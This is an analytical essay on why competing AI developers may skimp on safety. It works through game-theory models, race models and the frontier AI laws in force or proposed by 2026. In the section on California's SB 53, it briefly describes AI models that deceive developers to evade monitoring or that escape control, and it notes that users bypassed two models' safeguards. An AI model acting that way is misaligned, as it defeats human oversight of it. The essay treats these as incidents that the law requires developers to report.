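# Cooperation among AI developers when regulation does not bind them

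## Why each developer's caution depends on its rivals

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable at the time. Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities, study how people might misuse it, and hold it back if the results are bad. This work takes money and, above all, time. A company that takes the time when its competitors do not may lose customers and researchers to them, and the public may end up with a less carefully tested product anyway. Its managers may therefore decide to hurry even if they sincerely want the whole industry to move more carefully.

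Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Pollution and price wars are familiar examples. Competition law protects price wars because customers gain from them. When AI developers rush safety work, the public loses along with the companies, as it does with pollution.

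Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyzed this problem for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. They use "cooperation" to mean that companies still compete over research and products, but each keeps its safety work above some acceptable level on the understanding that the others will do the same.

### What usually keeps firms careful

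Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they rarely compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this mostly to outside pressures that make carelessness expensive. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, or pay less for them. Courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Regulators keep some products off the market and fine companies that break the rules.

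The authors doubted all three in the case of AI. Customers can punish only the carelessness they can see, and hardly any buyer can judge the safety of a large neural network, just as hardly any can judge aviation software. Buyers could wait to find out which systems fail, but those failures would still harm someone, and some may be irreversible. Much of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing. For example, when a court system buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its biases.

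Liability works badly for harm that is diffuse, enormous, or borne by future generations, who cannot sue. If AI systems gradually wear down people's trust in what they read online, no plaintiff can prove that one company caused the loss. The damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay, so a firm that counts only its own possible losses will give the worst cases too little weight.

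Regulators may know little more than customers do. In 2019 even developers had trouble measuring how dangerous a given model was, and a regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict as easily as too lax. Companies can also move abroad, and the technology may change faster than the rules. These arguments are based on how each pressure works, and Askell and colleagues did not measure how weak any of the pressures was. To study a bad case, they also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this.

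### Four ways a rule can fail to bind

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the problem as arising where regulation is "weak or non-existent". That phrase covers situations that affect a careful company quite differently.

If there is no rule, companies have to agree among themselves even on what counts as careful. OpenAI imagines a firm that has a promising image-recognition model but no full standard for testing it, and that fears being second. The firm releases the model and gambles on its own limited tests.

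Even when a rule exists, it may require too little. Every developer then complies, but competition can still discourage them from taking precautions beyond the legal minimum. In another of OpenAI's scenarios, a company's drone software meets the official limit on failures, but a feature that supposedly explains the software's decisions misleads its users. The regulators lack the expertise to notice this until a catastrophe occurs.

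A demanding rule that nobody enforces is arguably worse for a careful company than no rule, because the company bears the cost of compliance and its less scrupulous competitor does not. Fear of complying while rivals do not can also stop rules from being made. Askell and colleagues mention that some parties have refused strict limits on autonomous weapons because they could not monitor whether others kept them.

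Finally, a rule may be strict and well enforced but not apply to a foreign rival. A national law then slows only domestic companies. A law can influence foreign companies too if they must comply with it to sell in a market. For example, electronics makers everywhere had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not. But this works only on a developer that needs the market.

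### An example in numbers

Suppose two equally strong companies must each choose between being careful and being fast. Each company's payoff measures how good the outcome is for it overall, counting profit, reputation, and its own share of the damage if something goes badly wrong. If both are careful, each gets 4. If both are fast, neither gains ground and both sell riskier products, so each gets 2. A company that is careful alone gets 0. Suppose first that a company that is fast alone gets 5, and then that it gets 3.

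| What one company gets | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 4 | 0 |
| It is fast | 5, or 3 | 2 |

With a 5 in the table, a company does better by being fast whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both companies therefore choose speed and get 2 each, even though both being careful would have given them 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Its only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own, is for both to be fast.

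If speed against a careful rival brings 3, a company does better to be careful too, which brings 4. Speed is still the better answer to a fast rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together while either can catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both are fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

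If a company estimates the chance that its rival will be careful at *p*, care is worth 4*p* on average and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is therefore worth more only when *p* is above two thirds. If speed against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, the average value of speed rises to 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so speed is worth more even when the company is certain that its rival will be careful.

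### Why the two games need different remedies

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise does little, because each company would break it even if it were sure the other would keep its word. For the companies to cooperate, the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 3 on every fast company would turn the payoff of 5 into 2 and the payoff of 2 into −1, making care the better choice whatever the rival did. But when regulation does not bind, nobody can impose that penalty. Repeated dealings can partly replace it, because a company that expects to meet its rival again has retaliation to fear. However, Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once.

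In the assurance game, the companies need to be sure of each other, but nobody has to be punished. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this case about states, chiefly the United States and China, and about superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. One side can commit to restraint on condition that the other does the same, or the two can arrange to check on each other. Checking doesn't change the payoffs, and each side would still race if it caught the other racing, but neither would have a reason to start.

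The checks need not be perfect either. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that a side racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, as their argument requires (their printed table swaps these two numbers). Holding back is then the better choice for a side that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of the other doing the same. The worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

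So it matters a good deal which game AI developers are in, and the literature disagrees about this. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from the pessimistic model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the same model in *Against racing to AGI*, because they think it captures the view of those who want their country to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) In their version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4. They then argue that racing is more dangerous, and a lead less likely to bring lasting dominance, than supporters of racing think. This lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff to each side in a joint race to 1.

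They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is a weak result. By their revised numbers, a party loses nothing by racing against a restrained opponent and gains 1 by racing against a racing one, so it has no reason to hold back unless it can influence what the opponent does. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers. They also argue that a party can influence its opponent, and their case depends much more on that influence than on the table.

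*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the type of game depends on the chance of disaster. Each side either builds superintelligence or refrains. The first to build it either controls it and wins, or fails to control it and everyone is ruined. If neither builds, the payoff is 0. Building alone is a good bet only while the chance of winning times the value of winning, *W*, exceeds the chance of ruin times the loss from ruin, *D*. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of ruin passes *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if ruin is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if ruin is nine times as bad.

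Even in a stag hunt, restraint can require a lot of confidence in the other side. With the same nine-to-one ratio and the essay's assumption that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, an 11 percent chance of ruin is just past the point where the game becomes a stag hunt. Each side would then have to be about 90 percent sure of the other's restraint to be better off refraining. At a 20 percent chance of ruin, they would have to be only 44 percent sure. The essay also assumes that the parties agree about the danger. A company that thinks ruin is unlikely is playing a prisoner's dilemma by its own estimate, whatever its rival believes.

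A developer's caution also depends on how much a lead is worth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage. In that model, the prospect of coming second lowers the value of waiting, even though a catastrophe would hit everyone. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that the advantage is so large. They argue that AI methods leak quickly to competitors, customers switch easily between products, and there is no finish line. Askell and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2019, acknowledging that latecomers often do better than pioneers and limiting their analysis to cases with at least a moderate advantage to being first. But they did not think a race needed a finish line, since companies in a close contest have reason to hurry for as long as it lasts.

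### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues wrote the payoffs as variables and derived five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each condition corresponds to one number in the assurance version of the example, in which a company will be careful only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will be too.

High trust means a high *p*, the chance that the rival will be careful. A company can raise its rival's confidence in it by showing what it spends on safety, publicly committing to a standard, or working with the rival on safety tests. Shared upside is the payoff of 4 that each company gets when both are careful. Raising it to 5 lowers the confidence a company needs from two thirds to one half. Low exposure means that a company loses less by being careful alone. Raising its payoff in that case from 0 to 1 also lowers the confidence needed from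 two thirds to one half. The solder rule reduced exposure by protecting manufacturers who complied.

Low advantage concerns the company that is fast alone. If it gets 2 instead of 3, the threshold is one half once more. OpenAI's illustration is the USB connector: a manufacturer that departs from the standard gains nothing, because its plugs no longer fit. Shared downside is the 2 that each gets from a joint race, and cutting it to 1 has the same effect. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies saw that one operator's failure could hurt them all, and they set up and paid for a private inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. (That each change leads to exactly one half is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

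These conditions are less dependable in the prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does nothing, as the arithmetic showed. A larger shared upside helps if it raises the 4 for mutual care above the 5 for being fast alone, and a smaller advantage helps if it lowers that 5 below the 4. A worse shared downside can backfire. If racing became so dangerous that each company got −1 when both were fast, while being fast alone still brought 5, a company would do best to be careful when its rival was fast but fast when its rival was careful. A company that thought its rival more likely than not to be careful would therefore speed up, and more trust would strengthen the temptation. Askell and colleagues set such games aside in their footnotes, but a technology that is both very dangerous and very lucrative could plausibly produce one.

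They acknowledge other simplifications. Real companies choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to be careful. A company can also neglect safety unintentionally, and without a clear standard its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has.

### What the authors recommended

Four strategies follow from the conditions. The first is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks are negligible or that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. Second, companies should do research together where competition law allows it, for instance on formally verifying what a system can do, or on shared data for safety work. Third, they should open more of their development to outsiders by explaining release decisions, admitting visitors to their laboratories and paying people to find faults. Askell and colleagues prefer to do this in small reciprocal steps, so that neither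 side gains much by cheating on any one. Fourth, companies, governments and customers should reward high standards and penalise low ones, through praise, money, law, or industry-specific favours such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

Correcting beliefs, sharing research and opening up mostly give companies more information about one another, which is enough only if they are already in an assurance game. Joint research may do a little more, since making safety work cheaper narrows the advantage of skipping it. Rewards and penalties can change the temptation to skip it, but somebody has to administer them. Other industries' experience of doing without a regulator is not very encouraging. Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear inspectorate with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme of self-regulation, which most observers consider less successful. They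 suggest this is because the nuclear body has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. De Neufville (2021) reviewed the wider literature in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* and found that government regulation, private markets and self-organisation can each help, but that none of them solves the whole range of problems.

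### Whether talk of a race can start one

Some researchers object to describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the story of a race as a danger alongside an actual race, and looks for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. The numerical example shows how the story could do harm. Two companies in the assurance game can stably remain cautious and get 4 each. If each is persuaded that the other is probably rushing, *p* drops below two thirds, and both speed up and get 2. Each then has evidence that the warning was right.

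Competition can also make developers less cautious by weakening regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China to oppose regulation. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests of powerful models, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". If such arguments succeed, developers avoid penalties that might have discouraged them from moving fast. Arbel and Tokson add that laboratories can use the idea of a race as an excuse for neglecting safety, whether or not they feel any pressure.

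The objection does not easily apply to Askell and colleagues. They call it an open question whether AI development will produce a collective action problem at all, and they warn that adversarial rhetoric may be self-fulfilling, as may treating companies as mere profit-seekers. Studying a race is also a way to learn what would prevent one. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of competition over AI, defends its use of models on the grounds that too little data exists and that models can show which outcomes are possible and how a policy might affect them. The competition also goes beyond rhetoric. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, and in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option.

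How much the objection matters depends on what a company gets for being fast alone. If it really gets 5, it will be tempted to go fast, and gentler vocabulary would change little. If it really gets 3, careless talk could keep both companies from reaching the better outcome. Talk can also mislead managers about the payoff, since those who have heard often enough that the winner takes everything will act as though it were 5 when it is 3.

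## What AI laws demanded of frontier developers by December 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The three state laws require a company to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious accidents, but the company decides how careful the policy is. A developer can therefore obey all three and still cut back its safety work to keep up with a rival. The European law imposes stricter duties and larger fines.

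### The three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American legislation on frontier AI safety. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, and the law does not cover capable models trained with less of it.

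Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

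The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger to life. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially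 higher catastrophic risk. Lawmakers added the harm requirement by amendment before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely. The two states require identical frameworks and release reports, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have reason to believe one has occurred, which is less time than California allows. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they build, release or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement does not amount to licensing. A company that fails to file risks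 a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The more important change may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on what companies must report and publish.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) added an outside check on large developers. They must file a disclosure statement from 2027, and from 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

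Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that, by their text, the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American offices or revenue would be difficult, however.

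### Each company sets its own minimum

None of the three statutes sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed, and none lets an official stop a training run or a release because a model is dangerous. At most, they punish a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can therefore no longer quietly ignore what it has published, as it could with a voluntary pledge, but it may rewrite the framework if it explains why. It could also reserve the right to drop a safeguard when a competitor does without it, and then lawfully do so.

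California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which the campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. Lawmakers weakened its successor, SB 53, before passing it, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

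New York also dropped an audit requirement from its law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law.

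### The European Union's stronger powers

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

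Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so writing and following a policy may not be enough. But the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, and a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance, lets each signatory define its own criteria for acceptable risk.

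The Act has let the European Commission enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to halt a training run. Because the Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe, it protects careful companies in the same way as the European ban on lead solder.

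| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold for the main safety duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Annual revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
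| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to take a dangerous model off the market | No | No | No | Yes |

### Washington's position

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. According to Mills, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that same month that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that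 users could bypass the models' safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The government can therefore restrict a particular model, but it did so with a power designed for trade, and other developers can't easily tell from this case how to avoid the same treatment.

The White House also wants Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. According to Biometric Update, its 2026 framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children. An earlier attempt failed when congressional Republicans removed a block on state AI laws from the annual defense bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

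Later proposals paired preemption of state laws with federal rules. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, judged it the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the Act's narrower preemption in a statement carried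 by Capitol Releases.

A Senate draft reported in September would change the race most. It would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Preempting state laws can therefore loosen or tighten the limits on developers. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, companies would again have no rule to follow. If it passed something like the Senate draft, a company that skipped precautions could lose the early release it had hoped to gain.

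Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used powers it already had. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misdescribes its safeguards risks FTC action even without an AI statute. The state laws may help the FTC, because they require companies to make specific public statements that it can compare with their conduct. But a company that honestly discloses weak safeguards hasn't deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to show that it acted unfairly.

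### What a $1 million fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from the violation. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for being "large", and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue.

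Suppose a company can earn an extra $20 million by skipping a test that its framework promises and releasing a model two weeks early. If it has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined $1 million, the expected fine is $250,000. Even if it were certain to be fined, it would still be $19 million ahead, or $10 million ahead under the $10 million maximum that California abandoned. Prosecutors might count several violations in one episode, such as the skipped test and a false statement about it. With the same one-in-four chance of being caught, there would have to be more than 80 violations at $1 million each for the expected fines to exceed the gain.

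The European maximum, however, is 3 percent of revenue, or $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue. If the company expected the full fine, a detection chance of about 1.4 percent would be enough to deter the same violation. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the American statutes also tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual care gave each company a payoff of 4, a penalty above 1 on speed would have made mutual care stable, and a penalty above 2 would have made care the better choice whatever the rival did. If the payoff of 4 represents $500 million, those thresholds are $125 million and $250 million, and a $1 million fine is a penalty of 0.008. The comparison is rough because the payoffs also included reputation and the company's share of any disaster, but the fine is far below either threshold.

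Larger fines alone would not close the gap, because the state laws penalize broken promises and false or missing reports rather than danger itself. A company that faced a $250 million fine for breaking its framework would have good reason to write a less demanding one, so fines that large would need to be paired with a minimum standard.

### What disclosure can do

The arithmetic omits every consequence of a violation except the fine. New York and Illinois do not let private parties sue over violations of these acts, but all three states leave other legal duties in place. An injured person could sue for negligence and cite the company's own framework as evidence of the precautions it knew about. Investors misled by a false statement about safety could also sue.

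Employees may be the people most likely to expose a violation. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In a California court, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company must rely on older whistleblower laws. New York's act has no such protections.

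Disclosure may matter most to competitors. In the earlier assurance game, a company slows down if it thinks the probability that its rival is being careful is above two-thirds, so a clean audit that raised its estimate from 60 to 70 percent would lead it to slow down without a fine. The Illinois audit could therefore do more than the penalties, but only if the rival's framework is demanding enough for compliance to be reassuring. Incident reports will help less, since all three states keep them confidential and publish only anonymized totals. Neither audits nor incident reports would be enough to make a company slow down in a prisoner's dilemma.

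Besides regulators' difficulty in measuring risk, there are other serious arguments against imposing stricter rules early. A statute that prescribed particular tests could keep companies preparing for those tests after researchers had found better ones, whereas a framework can change within weeks. Heavy rules may also protect incumbents. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company taking in $500 million but only 0.004 percent for one taking in $50 billion.

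The revenue threshold in the state laws is meant to spare smaller companies this burden, but a well-funded newcomer can train a frontier model before it has much revenue. It must publish a basic report on each release and report critical incidents, but it needs no framework or audit, and the civil fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. If real companies behave like the players who leaned towards the unsafe option when they fell behind in the laboratory race, some of the companies with the strongest reason to hurry face the weakest requirements.

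## The 2013 race model and proposals to share the prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race among several teams to build the first advanced AI. They assumed that this AI would be very powerful and that a team could build it sooner by skipping precautions, and they asked how many precautions each team would skip. The teams differ in strength and can be careful to any degree, whereas the companies in the two-company example were equally strong and could choose only between care and speed.

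Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), with every value equally likely. It also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish their AIs.

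A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, point out that enmity can have two sources. The parties may already be rivals, or the technology may be so valuable that coming second is a serious loss whoever wins. Among companies, the second source is probably larger.

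The maximum µ determines how much talent and resources matter compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. That is enough to overtake any other team if µ is 0.1, but it seldom changes the order if µ is 10.

### When every team knows where it stands

If every team can see how capable the others are, the race is between the top two. The leader has a capability margin of Δ (delta) and a safety level of *s*.

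If the second team stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To overtake, it must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without tempting the second team to overtake. It has no reason to be less safe, since it wins anyway. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, it can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with only a brief justification, and Emery-Xu and colleagues later derived it as a special case of a more general model. They also worked out the second team's safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. This keeps the second team close enough that the leader would lose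 if it raised its own safety any further.

With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff from staying behind is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. It could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would not raise its payoff. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose. If enmity is 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

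At the higher enmity, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both had chosen full safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then have cut its safety to just under 0.8, won, and raised its expected payoff to almost 0.8. Full safety on both sides is an equilibrium only if the leader's margin is at least as large as the enmity. The model is useful for showing which changes make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are clearly not forecasts, since the formula gives a safety of 0 and certain disaster when the two teams are exactly level.

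### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. They argued that the last case was plausible because AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources well enough but had little idea how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

A team that knows nothing has to pick one safety level, *s*, for every situation it might be in. If it lowers *s* slightly, it wins a few races that it would have lost. The share of races it gains this way is the size of the cut divided by µ, and each is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* equals µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

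If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks because a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and they are unlikely to win.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
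| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Raising the number of teams from two to five makes disaster more likely in every column. Halving enmity or doubling the weight of capability makes it less likely. The effects of enmity and capability hold throughout the model, except where the risk is already zero. More teams, however, can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability has a large weight. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

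The paper's best-known result, as stated in its abstract, is that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The full results are more qualified. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but the third row of the table shows that letting every team know everything can be safer than letting each team know only about itself.

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know whether the race is close hesitates to make its AI more dangerous for an advantage it may not need. Teams that know more can take risks when risks help them most: a team that knows it is weak gambles, and two teams that know they are nearly level both cut safety, because a small cut decides the race. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on how often each situation arises. If teams know only about themselves, a really dangerous winner appears only when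 all of them are weak, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. If teams also know everything about each other, such a winner appears whenever the top two are close, which becomes rare much more slowly.

These results from the 2013 model concern knowledge of capability. Nothing in the model contradicts the earlier assurance game, in which a company that learned its rival was careful had reason to be careful too. An audit showing that a rival keeps its safety promises and a test score showing that the rival is two months behind are both "transparency", but the audit can make a developer more careful while the score can make it less careful.

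### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled two states racing for a dangerous military technology and added a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. When decisiveness is 0, each state is equally likely to win. At 6, a state with a net lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

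Luck reverses part of the result on information. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer below that. A state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks, and two states that learn they are close gain less from cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a field's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

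The paper illustrates both dangers with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Nikita Khrushchev boasted that it was. The United States hurried to catch up, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Because of secrecy, the country that was ahead had acted as if it were behind. In the case of satellites, public news set off the rush. President Eisenhower had given the American program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are not a strong test of it.

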